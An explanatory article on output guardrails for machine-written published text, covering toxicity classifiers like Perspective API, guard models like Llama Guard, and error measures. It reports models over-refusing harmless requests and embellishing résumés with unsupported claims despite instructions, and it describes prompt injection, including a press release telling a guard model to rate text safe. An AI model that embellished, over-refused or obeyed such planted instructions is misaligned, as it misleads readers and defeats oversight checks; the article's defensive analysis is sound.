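# Output guardrails for published AI text: toxicity classifiers, faithfulness checks and programmable rails

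## What an output guardrail does and why published text is a special case

An output guardrail automatically checks text from a language model (an AI system that writes text in response to a written prompt) before people read it. It compares each text with a set of rules, then lets it through, blocks it or changes it. Organisations that show machine-written text to the public use guardrails to catch abusive language, banned topics, breaches of brand rules and statements that the source material does not support.

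*Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's input, its output or both, and determines whether and how to intervene to reduce risk. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls that apply while a model is running, ties the intervention to a documented policy. This is useful because nobody can tell a correct intervention from a mistaken one without written rules. The policy's list of categories is called a taxonomy, and a breach is any text the policy forbids, whether or not a check catches it.

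A guardrail can be as simple as a list of banned phrases. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, also mention classifiers trained to recognise harmful content and a second language model that judges the output of the first. A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a policy. According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), most production systems put separate guard models on the input and the output. The large vendors provide guardrails in different ways. In Ansari's comparison, Amazon's cloud division AWS sells a configurable layer, OpenAI offers a free classifier that customers call before or after generating, Google lets customers set a blocking level for each of four harm categories, and Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers.

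### In the model, in the prompt, or outside both

People also use "guardrail" for safeguards that developers train into the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Constitutional AI replaces or supplements those human judgements with the model's own critiques of its answers, guided by written principles.

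A publisher gets this behaviour with the model. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) point out in *NeMo Guardrails*, which presents NVIDIA's toolkit of that name, that users cannot easily change trained-in behaviour once the model is running. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) adds that the training data cover only a small sample of possible interactions, and that models still refuse too many harmless requests. General training also leaves out requirements specific to one publisher, such as a rule against naming children in court reports. Ansari, citing earlier work, reports that fine-tuning, meaning further training on new material, can even disable the safety behaviour. Controls outside the model can keep working after fine-tuning.

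Instructions in the prompt are easier to add and more specific. A publisher can write "use only facts from the minutes" above the minutes, but the model may not comply. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, tested how well such instructions work. A model rewrote ten synthetic résumés for two job descriptions each, three times over, which gave 60 outputs for each version of the prompt. With an ordinary prompt, 58 of the 60 outputs contained at least one claim that the original résumé did not support, and the average was 6.80 unsupported claims per output. Adding strict factual rules to the prompt cut the average by 86%, to 0.92, but half of the outputs still contained at least one unsupported claim. A newer model without the rules produced unsupported claims in 90% of the outputs in a smaller batch.

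Rewriting a résumé is more likely to lead to embellishment than working from council minutes, so the rates may be different for news items, though the pattern is probably the same. Nobody was trying to trick the model, and the explicit instruction changed how often it embellished but didn't guarantee the result in any single case, so someone still has to check the output.

Takano calls those prompt rules a "prompt guardrail". The narrower term "guardrail layer" covers only a check that runs outside the generating model, on its input or its output, and can stop or change a text. The check may use the same model in a separate call. It still counts as a layer because ordinary software acts on the answer and stops a draft that fails, however the generating model behaved. The drawbacks are that every guard model needs its own run for every text and, as *Safety Beyond the Interface* stresses, an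 external check has no access to what happens inside the generating model. Rebedea and colleagues advise developers to combine runtime rails with trained-in safeguards and not to rely on the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

### One item through the pipeline

A regional publisher might generate 10,000 short items a day from council minutes, match reports and press releases. One might be a 120-word story about a planning committee's vote on a housing scheme.

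The input for an item combines a standing prompt that the publisher's staff wrote with a request for this particular meeting. The guardrail checks this input first. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a layer that tests the input against all the configured policies in parallel. If the input violates any of them, the layer returns a fixed message and discards the model's run. An input check can also alter the input. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* gives the example of masking sensitive data, which here might be an objector's telephone number.

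Next the system retrieves its sources, in this case the minutes and perhaps the agenda papers. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* places a check here too, to keep untrusted documents and passages away from the model. Retrieval also matters to a publisher because the draft is later checked against the retrieved documents. If the system fetches last month's minutes by mistake, an item can match its source and still be wrong about the vote.

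The model then writes the draft, guided by its training and the prompt instructions, and the output checks follow. *SafeGPT* (2026), a design for companies, runs several classifiers on the output in parallel. Some detect biased or harmful language, others test compliance with industry rules such as those on financial disclosure, and a consistency check compares claims with trusted sources where such sources exist. For the housing item, the consistency check would compare the reported vote with the minutes.

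Each check ends in a verdict, and for published text four verdicts cover the ground:

- **Allow:** the draft goes on unchanged.
- **Block:** the draft does not appear.
- **Transform:** software masks, rewrites or regenerates part of the draft or all of it.
- **Send to a person:** the draft waits until somebody has decided.

Existing systems divide the list slightly differently. AWS's layer returns a response unchanged, masks sensitive details in it, or replaces it with a blocking message. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for AI agents (systems that use software tools as well as write), defines five decisions: allow, deny, modify, pause for human approval, and defer when the context is insufficient or contradictory. An editor would handle the last two similarly, by having someone review the text.

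When checks disagree, a guardrail needs a rule for choosing between their verdicts. *MAS-Guard* (2026), also a design for agents, applies the most restrictive verdict, ranking blocking above a request for confirmation and confirmation above feedback. This rule is predictable and doesn't require another model to arbitrate. Under a similar rule, the housing item would go to a person if the comparison with the minutes sent it there, even if a toxicity classifier allowed it. *SafeGPT* tries automatic repair first and brings in a human reviewer only when repair fails. Repaired text can contain new errors, so Guardrails AI, an open-source tool that Dong and colleagues review, prompts the model for a corrected answer and then checks that answer too.

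If the guardrail allows an item, the publishing system releases it. AWS describes such an arrangement with the content management system Glide, in which newsroom software sends a request to the model through a guardrail layer that filters for topics and harmful content. This is a vendor's account of its own product, so it is good evidence of where the checks are placed but no evidence of how well they work.

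### What publication changes

Most guardrail products were developed around chat, where one person types and one person reads. Published text has a wider audience. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act treat a text as published when it is open to an "indeterminate, fairly large number of unrelated, potential readers", at once or one after another, with or without payment. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, writing about the draft guidelines, notes that private messages and internal documents do not count as published.

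The most helpful difference is that published text can wait for its checks. A chat user watches the reply appear, so every check either delays it or comes too late for some of it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a mode for each case. In the default mode, the guardrail holds back each chunk of the reply until it has been scanned. In the other mode, the user gets each chunk at once while the scan runs in the background, so unsuitable text may appear on the screen before the guardrail cuts off the rest, and masking is not available. No reader is waiting for the housing item, so the publisher can run several slow checks over the whole text or leave it until morning for an editor. A match result has to go out sooner, but it can usually wait a minute.

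Ansari describes output filtering as the main direct defence against hostile users, including those who attempt jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get a model to ignore its rules. When a publisher's own staff write the standing prompt, most of that threat goes away. But outsiders write the press releases the model draws on, and a release could contain text that the model treats as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. Someone who reads about the housing vote also has only the published item, with no sign of what the model was told to do or which documents it had, whereas a chat user knows what they asked and can ask again when the answer looks odd.

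Errors in published text also last longer and spread further. Archives and search engines keep the text, and other outlets may reuse it. *Michigan's newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others' reporting* (Howard, 2026) reports on Prism News, which uses AI to rewrite local journalism in northern Michigan. A rewrite of this kind could repeat a wrong vote count from the original story and might not pick up a later correction.

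Finally, the publisher answers for the text. In *AI in journalism*, Tobitt (2026) compiles *Press Gazette*'s running list of journalism's AI mishaps, and Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) warns that a newsroom that lets such mistakes through risks its reputation. European law also treats chatbots and published text differently. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the provider of a chatbot must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI. Anyone who professionally publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

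Publishers much like the imagined one already exist. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* describes Daily News, a company whose AI tools write articles from transcripts of municipal meetings and government documents. In early December 2026 it had 45 titles, 11 of them without a local editor. As one safeguard, the company uses AI to score each article's newsworthiness, sources and political leaning after publication. These scores may prompt corrections, but they are not a guardrail layer because the text is already out. In *Townbrief*, Kennedy mentions an AI outlet that covers council meetings in 19 communities around Boston, and four AI networks in the town of Lexington alone.

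Some systems fall between chat and publication. A chatbot on a public website must reply to strangers at once, but its operator is in effect addressing every visitor, and a mistaken answer to a common question may reach thousands of people one at a time. The summary that a search engine generates above its results is closer to publication, since the reader typed a query but may not have wanted a machine-written text. If the search company stores a summary and shows it to everyone who types the same words, the Commission's phrase about readers who arrive one after another seems to fit it better than it fits a private chat. The company could take its time checking stored summaries, as a newspaper could, but would have seconds at most to check a summary written afresh for each query.

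### The measures of error

Guardrail layers let some breaches through and block some acceptable texts. Amer and colleagues illustrate this with two useless guards, one that blocks everything and so never misses a breach, and one that passes everything and so never blocks an acceptable text. Because each guard avoids one kind of error completely, a single number cannot describe how well a check works.

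In Takano's study, an AI judge checked rewritten résumés for unsupported claims. To test the judge, a human reviewer examined 20 of the rewrites without seeing its answers, then rechecked every disagreement against the original résumé. Sixteen of the rewrites contained an unsupported claim. The judge caught 15 of those 16 and wrongly flagged one of the four clean rewrites.

| Measure | Definition | In the 20 outputs |
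|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all generated texts that are breaches before any check | 16 of 20, or 80% |
| Recall | Share of breaches that the check catches | 15 of 16, or 94% |
| Miss rate | Share of breaches that the check lets through | 1 of 16, or 6% |
| False-positive rate | Share of acceptable texts that the check wrongly flags | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| Precision | Share of flagged texts that are real breaches | 15 of 16, or 94% |
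| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 94% |

Recall and precision are equal here only because the judge made one error of each kind. Recall is calculated over the 16 outputs that were breaches, and precision over the 16 that the judge flagged, which is a different set. The false-positive rate is based on four clean outputs, so a different verdict on one of them would have changed it by 25 percentage points.

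F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). This harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. For example, a check with 50% precision and 100% recall has an F1 of 67%, while the ordinary average is 75%.

Many checks produce a score instead of a yes or no, so the publisher needs a threshold above which a text counts as a breach. With a threshold of 0.7, a draft that scores 0.8 counts as a breach.

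If the regional publisher's base rate is 1%, then 100 of the 10,000 drafts on an ordinary day are breaches, such as a vote count that the minutes contradict, an insult in a match report, or the name of a child whom the policy protects. The other 9,900 are fit to print. The 1% is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic easy, and a real publisher would have to measure its own rate by having people read a random sample of drafts.

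## Toxicity scores and what they measure

A common check for abusive language is a classifier that gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The best-known one is Perspective API, a free service from the Google unit Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave the discussion. Perspective also gives separate scores for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit language.

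Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace the part about leaving a discussion to a meeting at the start of the project between Jigsaw's team and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The team concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations, and built a tool to help websites moderate their comment sections. Even for comments, the link between toxicity and leaving is uncertain. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, cite a field experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

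A news item usually has no discussion for readers to leave, so a publisher who runs the housing story through Perspective learns roughly how the text would come across as a stranger's comment under an article.

### From raters' labels to a score

Three to ten paid raters marked whether each comment in Perspective's training data was toxic, according to ModsysML's *Google*, a page of notes from Jigsaw's documentation. If six out of ten said yes, the comment's label was 0.6. Jigsaw trained its models on millions of comments to predict the label of a comment nobody had rated.

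The label is the share of raters who objected, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean "80% toxic". If all ten raters find a mild insult slightly toxic, its label is 1.0. A veiled threat that only five of them recognise gets 0.5, though the threat is much worse.

Jigsaw interpreted the scores differently. In documentation that a user quotes on GitHub, it gives "You are an idiot" as an example and explains that a score of 0.8 means eight out of ten people would find it toxic. A Jigsaw engineer likewise told the news site VentureBeat, in *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*, that the scores "already represent probabilities".

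Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, tested that reading on tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They drew 1,000 tweets evenly across the range of scores, and five trained annotators labelled each one using Jigsaw's definition. A tweet with a score of about 0.7 had only a 20% chance of being judged toxic by a majority of the annotators.

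Part of the explanation is that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, as Hartmann and colleagues report from its technical notes. If the scores are accurate on that dataset, texts that score 0.8 are toxic by odds of four to one. Real streams of text contain far fewer toxic items. If 1% of the regional publisher's drafts were toxic, the odds before scoring would be 1 to 99. A score of 0.8 would multiply those odds by four, to 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%. This assumes that the classifier works as well on news drafts as on comments.

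The same point helps settle a disagreement about whether the scores are calibrated. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, treat the score as a probability because Jigsaw calibrated it, meaning that it adjusted the scores to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated. Scores can match the frequencies in a balanced dataset and still be far too high for the text a publisher produces.

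The "eight out of ten people" reading also depends on who those people are. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 17,280 people in the United States rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. All five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. The odds of calling a random comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for others, and 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. Among comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or above, the typical rater agreed that the comment was toxic only about half the time. The researchers deliberately picked many comments that people were likely to dispute, so agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary stream of comments.

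Perspective is much better at ranking texts. In the election study, a randomly chosen toxic tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one about 90% of the time. This is enough to decide which drafts an editor should read first. A publisher that wants real probabilities can follow the procedure Vidgen and colleagues recommend: score its own texts, sample evenly across the scores, have people label the sample, and fit a curve from scores to labels. On tweets they had held back, this cut the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.06.

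### Hate speech, profanity, incivility and unsafe advice

People often use toxicity scores to check for other kinds of bad text. These kinds overlap with toxicity, but each has its own test.

| Notion | What makes a text count | Where it differs from toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | It attacks people for a protected characteristic, such as race or religion | "You are an idiot" is toxic but attacks no group |
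| Profanity | It contains swear words, whatever their purpose | "Holy shit, you are perfect!" is profane and friendly |
| Incivility | It breaks the norms of respectful public debate | A sarcastic aside can be uncivil without driving anyone away |
| Unsafe advice | Following it could hurt someone | "Mix bleach with ammonia for a cleaner bathroom" is perfectly polite |

The last row matters to any publisher of household or health tips, because a toxicity check offers no protection there at all.

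Researchers have also confused toxicity with related concepts. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen were critiques. Of the rest, 83 tested it as a baseline against other classifiers, and the others used it to measure online discussion (50), filter training data for language models (29) or evaluate language models (61). Some of these papers set out to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, but measured toxicity without mentioning the difference.

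The review's starkest figure comes from a 2025 study by Gervais, Dye and Chin, who compared Perspective's scores with human coding of incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. If precision and recall were equal at that level, Perspective would catch a third of the uncivil tweets, and two thirds of the tweets it flagged would be civil. Perspective wasn't built to predict incivility, so the figure is better evidence of how poorly its scores substitute for a measure of incivility than of how well it finds open abuse.

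*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) found similar problems with news text. People rated 219 passages from programmes on PBS, MSNBC and Fox News. They found PBS the most civil of the three, but Perspective's scores made it look less civil than MSNBC. MSNBC's incivility tended to be sarcastic. One presenter asked whether anything in this presidency was really "done and dusted" before *Fox & Friends* said so. Raters gave the passage 7.5 out of 10 for incivility, and Perspective gave it 0.12. Perspective did better on the civil passages, only one of which scored above 0.5.

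Length may have caused some of the misses. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Talas and Hutchings that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit not mentioned in its published documentation. The passages from the news programmes averaged 207 words, so if the limit already applied then, Perspective scored less than half of a typical passage. It would score only about the first 80 words of the 120-word housing item and miss an objector's insult quoted in the last paragraph. Sending each sentence separately avoids the limit but gives the classifier even less context.

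### Quoted slurs, reclaimed slurs and polite contempt

Software could send Perspective the article or the earlier comment along with a text, but according to ModsysML's notes, the models did not use this context. The classifier therefore received much the same input whether someone was shouting a slur, reporting it or objecting to it.

A toxicity classifier may flag a court report because it quotes a slur that the defendant shouted. The closest evidence concerns counterspeech, replies to hateful remarks that often repeat them. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* describes a test by researchers at Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute and two other universities. Perspective correctly classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of the comments that denounced hate by quoting it or referring to it directly. These comments were written for the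 test, and one quoted word in a long court report may have less effect. The flag could still be useful if it sends the draft to an editor, who might want to see it anyway, but blocking the report automatically would be a mistake.

Reclaimed slurs cause a similar error. A drag performer who proudly uses an old insult in an interview isn't attacking anyone, but Hartmann and colleagues cite two 2021 studies in which Perspective flagged such language too often.

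Classifiers also make the opposite error, scoring polite hostility too low. A sentence such as "Families of that faith have never really fitted in on this street" contains no offensive word, and a reader needs background knowledge to recognize the insult. Hartmann and colleagues cite an earlier audit which found that Perspective systematically missed this kind of implicit hate. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* examined 100 comments that its raters had judged much more harshly than Perspective did, and 39% were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. Among 100 comments that Perspective had judged much more harshly than the raters did, 82% contained profanity that the raters did not find toxic. The table shows a similar case, a friendly sentence containing "holy shit" that scored 0.83.

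For a publisher of machine-written news, a classifier's failure to catch politely worded toxicity probably matters more than its mistakes with profanity. A language model drafting from council minutes is unlikely to swear, but it could repeat an insinuation from a public comment in neutral prose. The model may also have learned from such text. Developers including Google and DeepMind have used Perspective to filter training data, and hateful passages with low scores would have passed that filter.

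### Identity terms and dialect

Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported in 2018 that early toxicity models scored harmless sentences as toxic for naming an identity. The classic false positive is "I am a gay man." Slides from a Jigsaw talk at Data Council show that a model without any correction gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a score of 0.82.

According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, an audit showed that most training comments with terms for race, religion or gender were toxic, as the raters had labeled them. The model learned to treat the terms themselves as a sign of toxicity.

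Jigsaw modified Perspective to weaken the link between identity terms and high toxicity scores. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a large test set of real comments and new measures that compare the whole spread of scores between groups, since a single threshold can hide differences. Jigsaw's changes only partly worked. Hede and colleagues tried different sentence patterns from Jigsaw's and found that words such as "Black", "gay", "Muslim" and "feminist" still raised the scores. They also cite work in which "I am a blind person" scored much higher than "I am a tall person".

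Dialect bias is harder to remove because some of it comes from the raters. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues reported that classifiers overestimated the toxicity of African American English. Hede and colleagues, summarising this and related work, note that human annotators were also more likely to call the dialect toxic. Adding harmless examples helps less when the labels are skewed than when they are correct but the training data has too few such examples, as was the case for identity terms.

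These studies describe models that Jigsaw has since replaced. *A New Generation of Perspective API* presented a multilingual successor in 2022 that reads text character by character and uses techniques to reduce bias. Later research still reported uneven treatment, including across languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. They also cite a 2025 study in which German text scored higher than comparable text in other languages, and report that Perspective still missed hate against marginalised groups. Outsiders cannot trace the causes because Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were.

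### When the model changes without notice

RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset built by Gehman and colleagues, shows that these errors did not stay the same, which makes them harder for a publisher to accept. The team took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, a quarter from each of four bands of Perspective scores, and cut each sentence in half. The first half became a prompt for a language model to continue, and Perspective scored the result. All five models they tested, the newest of which was GPT-3, could turn harmless prompts into toxic text. With 25 attempts per prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was between 44% and 60%.

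In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same prompts with Perspective in February 2023. The number scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676. The paper gives the fall as 49%, a figure that Hartmann and colleagues repeat, but the two counts give 46%. Around 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic because Jigsaw had retrained the model in the meantime.

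The new scores may have been better, since retraining can remove false positives. The comparison did not test either set of scores against human judgement. But users could not choose a fixed version and often had no warning of a change. Jigsaw had a mailing list for announcements but told users it could not announce every update. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark, 24 models changed places in the main toxicity ranking, including one that rose from 35th to 23rd.

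The same shift could have roughly halved the number of drafts blocked by a publisher with a cutoff of 0.5, even if the publisher changed none of its own settings. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it regularly, and a publisher can do the same with a few hundred old drafts. A publisher can also use a downloadable classifier, which stays the same until the user replaces it. *Whispering Experts* (2024), a study of ways to make language models less toxic, switched to one for this reason, after checking that its verdicts agreed substantially with Perspective's.

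### Why publishers used it, and what comes next

Despite these faults, Perspective was popular because it was free, covered 18 languages and typically answered in a tenth of a second. At that speed, the regional publisher could check a day's 10,000 drafts one after another in about 17 minutes. Hartmann and colleagues list *The New York Times* and Vox Media among the publishers that built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

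Perspective was also reasonably good at detecting the open abuse it was built for. When Gehman and colleagues checked its verdicts against their own, they agreed on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 texts by the language model GPT-2. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) found nearly perfect agreement between Perspective and three human annotators on one set of machine-written texts, though it used a threshold of 0.3 and found lower agreement on another set. Hartmann and colleagues, who otherwise criticize Perspective severely, acknowledge that it beat academic hate speech classifiers in realistic tests, even though its own results were poor. Closed competitors may be no better, since, as Hartmann and colleagues also point out, Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it.

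Jigsaw's documentation for Perspective, in ModsysML's copy, advises against fully automated moderation and suggests using the scores to decide which comments moderators should read. By default, however, the Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, an add-on for comment sections, rejects any comment that scores above 0.8. If Perspective takes longer than 300 milliseconds to answer, the add-on skips the check and lets the comment through, which engineers call failing open.

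That setting will soon matter because Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. From January, any system that still depends on Perspective and fails open could publish everything unchecked, perhaps without anyone noticing.

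The replacements fall into two broad groups, the first of which is ready-made classifiers with fixed categories. Detoxify, the most widely used open one, covers seven languages. It was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and its developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent. OpenAI's free moderation service has thirteen categories, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the model may change while the name customers use to call it stays the same. A publisher that switches to it could again face retraining without notice.

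The other group is language models that follow written instructions, including guard models such as Llama Guard. On the support forum of Discourse, a maker of online community software, staff direct Perspective users to a feature that uses a general language model to sort posts by each community's own rules. One user replied that the model they had tried, an older version of Google's Gemini Flash, was no longer good enough for their community.

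The 2026 revision of *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate politicians' tweets from 0 to 3 under published instructions. The instructions were to ignore whether a claim was true and to treat criticism of policy as civil. The researchers also recorded the exact model version. Anyone can therefore read the definition used for scoring and rerun the test for as long as OpenAI offers that version.

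Written instructions do not remove the biases that Perspective's users found. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists a study of smaller models trained on the outputs of large language models, a common way to make a classifier that costs less to run. Such models often did worse on text about particular identities, which was not visible in their overall results. A publisher switching tools this month would do well to include the film festival, the court report and the polite remark about the neighbours among its first test drafts.

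## Safety classifiers that read a written policy

Perspective's users can choose a threshold, but they cannot change what counts as toxic. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, takes the rules as input along with the text, so anyone who runs it can try a new rule by editing the written policy. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Llama Guard* that the moderation services of the time, including Perspective, each enforced one fixed policy. Those services also did not distinguish between a user's question and an AI system's answer.

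### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

Meta built Llama Guard from the smallest version of Llama 2, a general language model. That version has 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough guide to how much it costs to run. For each check, software fills in a prompt with four parts:

1. The guidelines list numbered categories of breach and describe what a text may and may not do in each.
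2. The task tells the model whether to assess the user's messages or the AI system's.
3. The conversation contains the messages themselves.
4. The output format asks for "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the text is unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second.

Inan and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an AI system that replies, "Go to the zoo, steal one." The classifier should output "safe" when assessing the user, because the question breaks none of the rules, and "unsafe" followed by "O3", the code for criminal planning, when assessing the AI system. To check the housing story, the regional publisher would enter its own request as the user's message and the draft as the AI system's reply, then ask the classifier to assess the reply.

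Llama Guard's probability of answering "unsafe" can also serve as a score. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for Llama Guard, so the score is the probability that its first token is "unsafe". If that probability is 0.3, the model will normally write "safe", but a cautious publisher could set its threshold at 0.2 and hold the draft back. To get a score for one category, the publisher shows the model only that category.

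### Training with missing categories

Inan and colleagues built their dataset from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. They kept the first human message from each and had one of Meta's models write new replies, some helpful and some refusing. Meta's red team, staff who look for ways to make AI systems misbehave, then labelled every message and reply as safe or unsafe and named the category. The researchers used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 labelled pairs to train the model and the rest to test it. The dataset covered the categories unevenly, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 166 about illegal weapons and 89 about suicide and self-harm.

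If every training example had listed the same six categories, the model could have ignored the guidelines and learned only which texts the red team marked unsafe. The researchers therefore varied the list. In some examples, they removed random categories that the text did not violate and kept the label. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe".

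The correct answer for the advice to steal a tiger is "unsafe" when criminal planning is on the list and "safe" when it is not, so the model can only get both right by checking which categories it has been given. The researchers also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise that "O3" meant criminal planning.

This training teaches a model to switch familiar categories on and off. Applying an unfamiliar one, such as a ban on naming children in court reports, is harder, and the 2023 evidence on that is limited. On 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy, Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.837 with its original categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. This measure averages precision over all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Adding two to four examples per category raised the score to 0.872. Changing the categories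 alone made little difference, probably because the two policies overlapped heavily.

The other 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest. On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.953 for responses, against 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.699 for Perspective. Llama Guard had an advantage there because its training data came from the same source and followed the same policy. Perspective scored 0.048 on responses about illegal weapons, which it had no category for. The gap was smaller on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts that none of the three had trained on. Llama Guard scored 0.626, OpenAI 0.588 and Perspective 0.532.

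Inan and colleagues also warn that Llama Guard may be vulnerable to prompt injection. If a press release contained an instruction to rate the text as safe and the draft repeated it, the model would read that instruction and might follow it.

### Llama Guard 4 and the MLCommons categories

Meta has rebuilt Llama Guard on each new generation of its general models. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI systems that reason in writing, lists Llama Guard 2 and two sizes of Llama Guard 3 from 2024, and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 from 2025. It marks all of them as lacking support for user-defined categories, but Inan and colleagues reported success with new policies in the prompt. Users can write any category into the prompt, though Meta trained each version on a fixed list.

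Llama Guard 3 follows a list of 13 hazards from MLCommons, an industry group that develops shared tests for AI. According to *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, Meta hoped a common taxonomy would make guard models easier to compare. Meta added a fourteenth category for attempts to abuse tools that run code. It also trained the model in eight languages and, to reduce false alarms, included harmless requests that language models tend to refuse. Llama Guard 4 keeps the 14 categories and can read images as well as text.

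Six of the categories are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm. Five of them apply only to text that enables, encourages or endorses the act, so a report of an assault trial does not violate the policy. This should make Llama Guard better suited to news than a toxicity classifier. The child sexual exploitation category also covers text that describes the abuse. Read literally, it includes a sober report of a court case, which a publisher would want to send to an editor rather than block.

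The hate, sexual content and privacy categories are closer to everyday moderation. No category covers swearing or ordinary insults, so a match report that calls the referee an idiot complies with the policy. A publisher that wants to catch such language needs another rule or another classifier.

The remaining four matter most to a publisher, because an ordinary news item can breach them without a hostile word:

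| Category | What counts as a breach | Possible example | What a checker would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A verifiably false statement likely to harm a living person's reputation | A councillor voted on her brother's planning application | Whether she did |
| Elections | False information about how elections work, including when, where and how to vote | The polls close at nine | The real closing time |
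| Specialised advice | Specialist financial, medical or legal advice, or a suggestion that something dangerous is safe | The tip about mixing bleach and ammonia | Some chemistry |
| Intellectual property | Text that may violate somebody else's rights | Three paragraphs copied from a rival's match report | The rival's report, and any permission |

Specialised advice is the only one of these that a model can often judge from the draft alone. It covers cases like the polite cleaning tip, which toxicity scores miss. It may also flag sound medical advice, such as a pharmacist's column.

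For the other three, a guard model has only the draft and what it learned in training. Meta warns that defamation, intellectual property and elections may need up-to-date facts. NVIDIA, which hosts Llama Guard 4, says users who are especially exposed to these hazards should add more complex systems. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polish classifier that leaves out disinformation and copyright, partly because facts change and a short text rarely contains the context needed. A "safe" from Llama Guard provides little assurance about the claim concerning the councillor, because the model has not compared it with the minutes.

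### What later designs changed

Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen Team, adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe for texts whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers found such texts without asking people to mark them. They split their training data in half and trained two models on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples to make one stricter than the other. Each pair of models then labelled the half it had not seen, and the developers labelled a text controversial when the two models disagreed.

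Users can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe. The better mode depends on how strictly the test is labeled. On OpenAI's set of prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 81.3% in loose mode and 68.8% in strict mode. On Aegis, which has stricter labels, it had 76.0% in loose mode and 91.4% in strict mode. Much of the apparent error on these benchmarks is disagreement about what counts as unsafe. A publisher can do better than either mode by sending drafts labeled controversial to a person.

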